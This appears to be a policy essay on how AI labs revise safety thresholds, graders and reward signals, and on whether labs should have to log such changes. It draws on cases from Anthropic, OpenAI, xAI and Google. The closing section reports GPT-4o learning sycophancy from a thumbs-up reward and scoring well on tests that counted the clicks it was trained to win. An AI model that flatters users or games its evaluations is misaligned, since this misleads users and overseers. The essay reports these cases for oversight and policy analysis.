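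METR has gained more access since then, which Anthropic linked to its September commitment to stronger independent assessment. In October the company took in six METR staff with access comparable to an employee's. It gave up the right to veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). So far, the fear that a lab will punish a candid auditor has not come true at Anthropic. The test will come when a reviewer concludes that a valuable model should not have been released. In the meantime, METR could make a cheap improvement that Gyges suggests and have an accounting firm publicly review it for conflicts of interest.

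Publishing disagreement does less to address the shortage of auditors. METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction work directly on evaluating models. Six people inside a company of thousands can examine a few important decisions closely, but they cannot follow every adjustment to every reward signal. Adding auditors also creates more places from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

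A regulator would solve the problem of access, because a lab cannot dismiss it. The EU's AI Office can already demand information from developers by law, whereas under the White House accord that Anthropic signed in September, companies only pledge to work with outside auditors. But a regulator needs staff who can tell an important grader change from a trivial one. A single model can go through several major updates in a year, as GPT-4o did. If several labs reported every change, a small office could receive far more notices than it could read. Letting labs report only the changes they considered material would again let them decide what the regulator sees, unless it could inspect the full records for omissions.

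## The case against a duty to disclose changes

A public log and a confidential reporting rule both let someone outside the lab decide what the lab must record. The alternative is to let the labs decide. They already volunteer some information, as OpenAI did when it warned readers that its graders change, and their staff know better than any legislator which changes matter. A duty to disclose could also lead people to make worse decisions because they expect to have to defend them in public.

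### Karnofsky's account of pressure at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of a responsible scaling policy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that the company adopted in February 2026. When he explained the rewrite, he described how the old policy had affected people's judgment inside the company.

People generally took the policy to mean that, above certain levels of ability, Anthropic would need safeguards strong enough to stop state-backed attackers. Its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such safeguards in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A finding that a model had reached those levels could therefore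 have done the company great damage, and he thought the public would gain little because competitors would carry on. He therefore felt pressure to conclude that the models were below those levels, or that the safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky's account calls for some caution because he wanted the requirement gone, though it is also an awkward admission for an employee to make. If he is right, the pressure came from what Anthropic would have to do after the finding. Under a duty to disclose changes, Anthropic could still have raised the threshold, replaced the tests or dropped the pause, as long as it recorded what it had done. Karnofsky's remedy kept publication and removed the pause. He expects Anthropic's published risk reports to be more honest now that a bad conclusion no longer triggers a drastic penalty.

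Karnofsky also gives an example of disclosure working well. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Since then, when staff have considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how they work, someone has often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. Karnofsky calls this "a nice dynamic" because it discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't forbid them. This is rare evidence from inside a lab that having to explain changes can deter bad ones, though it comes from one employee of one company.

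Part of Karnofsky's argument does count against disclosure. He objects to critics who treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, and he worries that people will become afraid to admit mistakes. A change log could add to that fear. Suppose a lab finds that its grader has been passing laboratory procedures that would fail in practice. A more accurate grader would lower the new model's danger score, but staff might keep the faulty grader to avoid a headline about an easier test. The gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed-up also suggests that publication can influence a judgment even when no pause is at stake. Still, explaining a change is a much smaller penalty than stopping work.

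### Tests that change faster than a board can approve them

Anthropic had already given up a firm commitment in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the best ones changed too often for its board to approve. Its staff then had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter schedule led its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

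Later experience supports the company on this point. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If Anthropic had bound itself to its 2023 tests, it would have been relying on measures that were no longer very informative.

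If the best tests change with nearly every model, labs shouldn't need permission to change a test, but that is a poor reason to let them change it without telling anyone. A lab that only has to record a change can still switch tests the same afternoon. Frequent changes also make the record more useful to readers, because old and new scores will seldom be comparable.

Anthropic's reasoning is a stronger argument against pre-specification, where a lab fixes the measure and the pass mark before it sees the results. But a lab doesn't have to fix them for years or take them to its board. It could write down the tests for one model a few weeks before running them, then note any that it replaced and why. The staff time required is a stronger objection. Running two automated graders over the same stored answers takes fairly little effort, but if biologists grade the answers by hand, grading them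 twice could take time away from designing a better test.

### Whether labs would promise less

A lab that publishes an exact threshold and later raises it can look worse than one that never published a threshold. xAI put a number in its honesty rule, which is the only reason critics could catch it releasing a model that failed the rule. A cautious company might conclude that it should avoid numbers. Karnofsky gives some direct evidence for this worry when he writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought, as many critics do, that loosening it later was dishonourable.

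California's AI safety law, SB 53, may strengthen companies' incentive to write vague safety frameworks. The law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but it requires a company to follow whatever it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company therefore takes on more legal risk if its framework is precise.

In February 2026, within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken the law and could owe millions of dollars in fines. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, took no side on the allegation in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), but he noted that OpenAI's policies had not changed. OpenAI had published them as voluntary commitments, and the law now required it to follow them, even where they were ambiguous. Other labs could reasonably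 respond by writing their next frameworks more loosely.

That legal risk comes from a duty to keep promises, and labs could have a duty to disclose changes without one. A visible retreat would still be embarrassing, but this affects thresholds much more than graders or reward models. However little a lab promises, it still has to score its models with something and can record when it changes that, so it couldn't avoid keeping such a log by writing a vaguer policy.

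The log can at least show when a lab makes a threshold vaguer. Under Zhu's proposal, a lab that replaced "must score below 50" with "should perform acceptably" would have to list the edit. But a new company could start with vague thresholds and have no such edit to list. To avoid automatically ranking a lab that weakened a promise below one that never made it, critics would need to compare every lab against the same list of desirable commitments, and a disclosure law can't make them do that.

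### Too many changes to read

Nobody outside the labs seems to have counted how often labs adjust their reward signals, but the number is probably large, since a single update can combine many small adjustments. Labs are also releasing models faster. Ball estimates that new models came every six to nine months before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and every three to four months afterwards. He thinks automated research could shorten the gap to one or two months.

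Important entries could be hard to find in a full log. Suppose a lab adjusts its reward signals 400 times in a year, and four of the adjustments matter. A reader who has time to study only 20 entries, picked at random, has about a 19% chance of seeing any of the four. If the lab marks 40 entries as possibly material, including those four, and the reader picks 20 from that shorter list, the chance rises to about 95%. It falls to zero if the lab leaves all four off the list, whether by mistake or on purpose.

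A useful public log has to be selective. Anthropic already promises to report only "noteworthy" changes and deviations for its safeguards, usually in its next risk report. Because the lab decides what is noteworthy, a regulator or auditor would still need access to the full record to check the selection.

It would also help to compare whole releases, because a list of individually important changes might miss the combined effect of several that look trivial alone. A lab could describe how the reward signals behind a new model differ from those behind the previous one, and leave out the experiments it abandoned in between. Even with a release every two months, it would need to make only six comparisons a year.

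Compiling a change log may take less work than it seems. One of Anthropic's published goals is to keep centralised records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI search them for problems, including training that departs from its constitution. If Anthropic achieves this, much of the information needed for a change log will exist whether or not a law requires one.

Volume is a much weaker objection to disclosing threshold changes. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Such frequent revision may make the policy harder to rely on, but a specialist can easily read all the changes.

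### Reward design as a trade secret

A log of changes might reveal more to competitors than a description of the finished system, because they would also learn what had failed. If a lab disclosed that it had halved the weight on users' ratings because the ratings rewarded flattery, then tried two replacements and kept the second, a competitor could skip the same experiments. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting work that took a great deal of computing power.

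But a lab can often disclose that something changed, and what effect it had, without explaining how it made the change. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something similar in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that labs should announce when a model first reaches a major new capability, without having to reveal proprietary details of how they achieved it. An entry about reward signals might read: "We now give user approval less weight relative to correctness. In our tests, the model's rate of agreement with false statements fell from 12% to 7%." This would not reveal the new weights or the method to competitors.

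SB 53 already lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A draft federal law by Ball (2025), the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would allow similar redactions if the company described its justification and kept an unredacted copy for five years. An investigator could later use that copy to check whether the company had redacted a trade secret or just something embarrassing.

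A duty to disclose that allowed redactions would also make the lab justify each omission. At present the burden falls on those who want to disclose. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written just after months of work on a public account of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance "every scrap of information" they want to share.

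Sometimes a lab can't usefully describe a change without revealing a trade secret. If it invents a new kind of reward model, it may be able to publish little more than "we replaced our reward model", which is nearly useless, and only someone given the details in confidence could judge the change. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to hide changes to a grader that a lab uses only to test for dangerous abilities, since that grader doesn't make the product better. The better reasons for withholding it are that it may contain dangerous information and that people or models might learn to game it.

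### Rules that freeze immature methods

Ball has argued since 2024 that governments are trying to regulate AI before anyone knows what good practice looks like. In *Quick Hits* (2024), he compared AI with cars, for which American brake standards specify how many times a car must stop from 60 miles per hour and how hard the driver may press the pedal. He thought nobody could yet write comparable standards for AI models, and that research should come first, then standards, then laws. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that "regulation invites path dependency". In February 2026 he still opposed safety standards for frontier models, because he thought officials would probably make the labs' practices worse.

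Anthropic's difficulties support his argument. The company revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the people who wrote the threshold had to revise it twice within five months, a legislature would probably not have got it right the first time.

This is an argument against telling labs how to test, and Ball doesn't extend it to disclosure. His draft law calls prescriptive regulation inappropriate while a technology is young. But if a developer has at least 25 million monthly users and minors might foreseeably use its products, the draft would require it to publish a behaviour specification, keep every earlier version in a public archive, and keep a change log giving the date and reason for each substantive amendment. Ball opposed the early versions of SB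 1047, which would have barred the release of models that failed defined safety tests (Stanford Law School, *California's Disclosure Gambit*, 2026), but he later supported SB 53. He considers SB 53's lack of prescribed methods partly a strength, and is more troubled that nobody verifies whether labs follow their own plans.

His support is limited, since the change log in his draft covers the behaviour specification but not graders or reward models. For three years, the draft would also stop states from imposing new disclosure mandates on how developers train, test or release models, because he wants one national rule. He took these positions before he announced in mid-2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

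Companies and trade groups also disagree about disclosure laws. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes an analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress saying that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and creates "a compliance minefield without clear standards". Anthropic, which backed the bill, argued in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that disclosure could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further rules are needed. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks there is still too little evidence to justify regulation.

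The complaint about unclear standards is harder to answer, because making the standards clearer could worsen the problem Ball raises. A law that defines exactly which changes labs must report may lock in today's definitions of graders and reward models, but if it requires them to report only "material changes", a lab can't be sure it has complied.

Even a rule that only requires disclosure can become outdated. SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models it covers, and Ball expects that test to age badly. He also points out that future models might learn new skills by updating themselves while people use them. A duty to report changes with each new release would then miss much of what mattered, because a reward signal could keep reshaping a model for months between releases.

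## How labs have revised their release thresholds

Since 2025, critics have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of weakening their safety rules or ignoring them. The companies' documents support some of these accusations. Most of the edits that critics called quiet appeared in a public change log or announcement, though not always where a reader would look first. Other disputes were about rules whose wording had not changed.

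### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's early policies sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 safeguards had to make it hard for criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups to misuse a model or steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-4 safeguards would have to protect the weights against states. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before reaching it.

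Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. It said in the change log that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that day, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. That revision changed what the levels meant, but Anthropic's change log dates the decision to drop the promise to March 2025.

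Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, which is partly right. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, Anthropic expected a model to need ASL-4 safeguards if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But it left the details of those safeguards for a future update. The policy also lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that Obsolete found in the 2023 promise.

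The article was therefore right about the substance, but "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic said in the change log at the end of the policy that it had decided not to keep the promise. However, its web page of policy updates described only the new promise and didn't mention the one it replaced. Obsolete later updated the article to say that a redline linked from that page discussed the change.

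On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The revised version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so an employee with ordinary computer skills and the right permissions counts as sophisticated. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, so a reader who skipped the footnote could have missed the change.

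Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it. It also thought that the "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. It gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered.

Anthropic disclosed the edit in its change log, in a redline and on its updates page. But it did not say whether its security had met the old standard, so Greenblatt's suspicion that the company had been breaking its own rule remains unresolved.

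### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The main differences are clear from a comparison of version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026):

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Plans for the company, plus recommendations for the industry that Anthropic cannot commit to following alone |
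| A model that helps experts make advanced weapons | Anthropic expects to need ASL-4 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| A model that dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments and published reports |
| If safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, or else restrictions on release and training | A promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

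These are large reductions in what Anthropic promised to do on its own. The company also added duties, including the regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI valued both for transparency, and thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But its researchers worried that other labs would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything.

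Anthropic answered that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky's worries about pressure on the company's judgment motivated much of the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

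On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would have crossed a threshold in version 2.2 of its policy. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. A new policy without that threshold took effect on 24 February, and the same day Anthropic began using a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company.

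The missing threshold may be less suspicious than it looks. According to the documents, Anthropic replaced it with one for models that could plausibly sabotage important work, and believed that several of its past models would already meet the new one. It is therefore unlikely that Anthropic was trying to put the threshold out of reach. A rewrite on this scale must also have taken a long time to prepare. The loss of the ASL-4 requirements matters more, because Anthropic was much closer to needing those safeguards than it had been in 2023.

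The rewrite was obvious, but its details were easy to miss. Anthropic's change-log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate explanation, and the updates page has no redline for it. Readers have to compare the two texts to notice that version 3.0's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 2.2 also covered nuclear and radiological ones.

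### A new definition of help with novel weapons

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that help people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

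Under the new wording, which is still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now needs only the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

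The revision made one part of the threshold harder to meet and another part easier. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to make something far worse than COVID-19, but doesn't replace the team's specialist, would probably cross the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would cross only the new threshold.

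For models available now, the harder part, whether a model can significantly help expert teams, probably matters more, because AI generally becomes able to help an expert well before it can replace one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 the month after the change. In September it concluded that their successors could not replace the rare experts. It may also have concluded that they could not significantly help such teams, but the public doesn't know. Anthropic could have told readers by applying the old and new definitions to the same evidence, much as a lab can run an old and a new grader on the same answers.

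Anthropic published a redline and a change-log entry, but explained only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. Anthropic discussed the change again in a section on policy revisions in its August risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major safety reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions had changed from simple statements to more specific ones.

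### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed more often than any other. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that this wording was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity.

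Publication worked here as its supporters hope, because outsiders read the rule, found a flaw and got it fixed within six weeks. But the choice also favoured Anthropic, since a lab would normally reach the productivity condition first. Anthropic wrote on its updates page that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the definition better reflect its intent.

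Five days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company had found that the model's gains were above the previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI doing the research. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Because the case was so close, readers needed to know exactly which definition the company had used.

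Anthropic now explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a lab's computing power triples and its methods become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress now happen in one, but progress is no faster than before. To cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace expected without much AI help and the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without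 it. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and likely that continuing the trend would bring still more acceleration. A model can also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

The July entry is the best in Anthropic's change log because it gives the question that arose, the answer and the reason, which is that Anthropic wants to detect the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. But the timing was awkward. The new definition came a week before 15 July, and METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by that date. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, after METR had published its broader study of Anthropic,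 METR staff member Cotra thought the models had crossed the threshold. Writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she based this on her reading of METR's public report and the July definition.

Anthropic agreed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it warned investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it filed a new version of the investor document, announcing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed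 one.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Because the policy had not changed, a reader who followed every change to it could still have missed the news that Anthropic had met its most important threshold. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind the decision. Five days earlier, Anthropic had stopped METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models.

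Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, once the threshold is met, heavily redacted risk reports on such models need outside review. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause made Anthropic's release rules stricter, at least for a while, without changing any threshold. Since April, the policy has made clear that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should.

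### Whether Anthropic missed a deadline for Mythos

Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of a new model's risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it used only internally posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

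Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its risk discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Several large technology companies had already been using the model for weeks, with access to software that much of the internet depends on. The post's best evidence is that Anthropic cited this rule in the system card as its reason for publishing. If limited access for selected companies counted as public deployment on 7 April, it presumably counted in the preceding weeks too.

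A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means one that members of the public can use, and that Mythos Preview was not available to them. The commenter thought the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier draft, perhaps written when Anthropic planned a wider release. Others answered that Anthropic should not get the benefit of the doubt when it writes ambiguous commitments.

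The post is more tentative about the rule for internal models, and the policy's wording supports that caution. The 30 days start when Anthropic "determines" that a model poses significant extra risk, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Anthropic described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the increase was significant. The documents therefore don't prove a breach of either rule, though Anthropic could delay the 30-day deadline by not making a determination.

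Meanwhile, Anthropic also edited the rule. According to the post, version 3.0 compared a new model's risks with those of public models, while version 3.1 compared them with those of models in a previous risk report. Anthropic made the edit on 2 April, too late to affect a deadline that would have passed in March. Its change-log entry lists three other changes and then only "minor edits for style or clarity". This small edit is the clearest example of a change that Anthropic did not identify in its log, although a careful reader could have found it in the redline.

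Anthropic revised the rule again in May and described the change in the log as refining its approach. In the current policy, the 30-day rule for internal models covers risks from misalignment and automated research, but no longer covers those from chemical and biological weapons. The policy still doesn't define public deployment or say when Anthropic must decide whether an internal model qualifies.

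### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced its safety framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The old framework treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories. A model reached the Critical level if its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI would address persuasion through its behaviour specification, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A high persuasion score would therefore no longer block a release under the framework.

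OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not belong in the framework, which should cover only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Mowshowitz found this "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society would have to handle much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its new list of research categories, which included nuclear and radiological risks and several others that OpenAI did not yet think met its criteria.

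The announcement also introduced the clause on rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI's own wording is more limited, because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI doesn't mention releasing Critical models, but it also doesn't say how far it could lower the requirements for one.

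Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, having previously refused to release any model with more than "medium risk". The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old framework rated a model's risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. The new framework rates the ability itself and assesses the safeguards separately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, called this structure more sensible and welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how certain it had to be that safeguards worked.

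OpenAI announced the changes on persuasion and rivals. It did not mention in that announcement that it had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which was Adler's complaint. This is the clearest example among the edits that critics have called quiet.

OpenAI's next major changes took effect before it had rewritten the framework. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and would revise the framework to match. It had already paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and tightened monitoring and security for Astra, which it suspected could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Comparing the framework's versions at the time would not have revealed the new requirements.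 The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to explain them.

### Disputes over unchanged rules

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 concerned one requirement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

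Both sides may have interpreted the framework honestly, but OpenAI's interpretation is hard to check. In April 2025, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy among its research categories, for which it was still developing advanced tests. Its interpretation therefore made a mandatory safeguard depend on an ability it did not yet have a mature way to measure. If OpenAI had recorded this interpretation when it adopted the framework, critics could have objected ten months before the release.

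xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, published in August 2025, was much clearer. It had no exception for coding models such as the one that xAI released a week later with a score of 71.9%. The company's defence, that the limit did not apply to a model for coding, has some logic, because a programmer may rely less on a coding tool's honesty about general facts than a user of a chatbot does. But xAI could have written the exception into the rule beforehand. Because it did so only after the model had failed, this is the clearest case here of a company reading a rule in its own favour.

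In February 2026, critics asked why Google had upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on difficult problems, without releasing a new safety report. The dispute seems to have been about whether a more powerful mode counts as a new model, rather than about a revised threshold. Google had faced similar criticism in spring 2025, when it released its flagship model weeks before the model's safety report. Obsolete described the first version of that report as light on details.

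### Which cases a change log would have exposed

Sorting the cases by kind shows how much a change log could have added.

| Case | Timing | Kind of change | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops the ASL-4 promise | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | Edited rule | Change log |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Edited rule | Change log and redline |
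| Anthropic rewrites its policy | Day it began using Mythos Preview internally | Edited rule | Announcement, but no redline |
| Anthropic clarifies the research threshold | 5 days before it announced Mythos Preview | Edited rule | Change log and redline |
| Anthropic redefines the novel-weapons threshold | Month before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Edited rule | Change log and redline |
| Anthropic redefines the research threshold | 7 days before METR's assessment date | Edited rule | Detailed change log |
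| OpenAI removes persuasion | 1 day before o3 | Edited rule | Announcement |
| OpenAI adds the clause on rivals | 1 day before o3 | Edited rule | Announcement |
| OpenAI drops tests of fine-tuned models | 1 day before o3 | Edited rule | New framework, but no mention in the announcement |
| xAI exempts a coding model | At release | Interpretation | The limit and the score |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex | At release | Interpretation | Its reading of the rule |
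| Anthropic publishes the Mythos risk discussion | 42 days after internal use began | Interpretation | The discussion, but no account of when the rule applied |
| Google upgrades Deep Think | At release | No known change | No new safety report at release |
| Anthropic meets the research threshold | 1 day after the Mythos 5.2 system card | New finding under the same rule | Securities filing |

Nine of the fourteen cases were edits to a written rule, which a complete change log would have revealed. The companies had already logged or announced eight of these in some form, so a mandatory log would have added only one case, OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of fine-tuned models. It would also have revealed details that readers had to find for themselves, such as the removal of nuclear weapons from Anthropic's thresholds. The entry on novel weapons would have been far more useful if companies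 also had to say whether each edit made a rule stricter or weaker.

A log of edits would not have exposed any of the three disputes about interpretation, because the texts stayed the same or changed too late to matter. A log that also recorded interpretations could have helped with all three if each company had written down its interpretation before needing to rely on it. Critics would have learned little from an entry written on the day of release beyond what xAI and OpenAI told them anyway.

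Most of these cases became known because somebody noticed a change and complained, so they are not a fair sample. They probably make disclosure look better than it is, because they leave out changes that nobody could find. Zhu compared whole documents and found that companies' explanations failed to identify most material changes.

The same bias may explain why none of the fourteen cases is a change to tests, testing conditions or graders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged making such changes. Critics found most of the edits above by comparing published versions of a policy, but labs don't publish versions of their graders.

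## What reward and grader changes have done to released models

Most of what the public knows about training changes comes from accounts labs wrote after something went wrong. OpenAI has explained two cases in which a reward signal gave its models unwanted habits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also each disclosed that graders read reasoning the labs had meant to exclude from grading.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

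OpenAI combined several changes in the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, aiming to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them.

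Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user approval. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns a higher reward as long as the primary signal has more than 62.5% of the weight. Suppose its weight starts at 75% and two changes each lower it by seven percentage points. Either change alone leaves it at 68%, so a lab that tested them separately would see no problem. Both together leave it at 61%, and training begins to reinforce flattery.

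OpenAI tested the combined model offline, on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks among their measures, and the model had just been trained to get those clicks. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers had improved.

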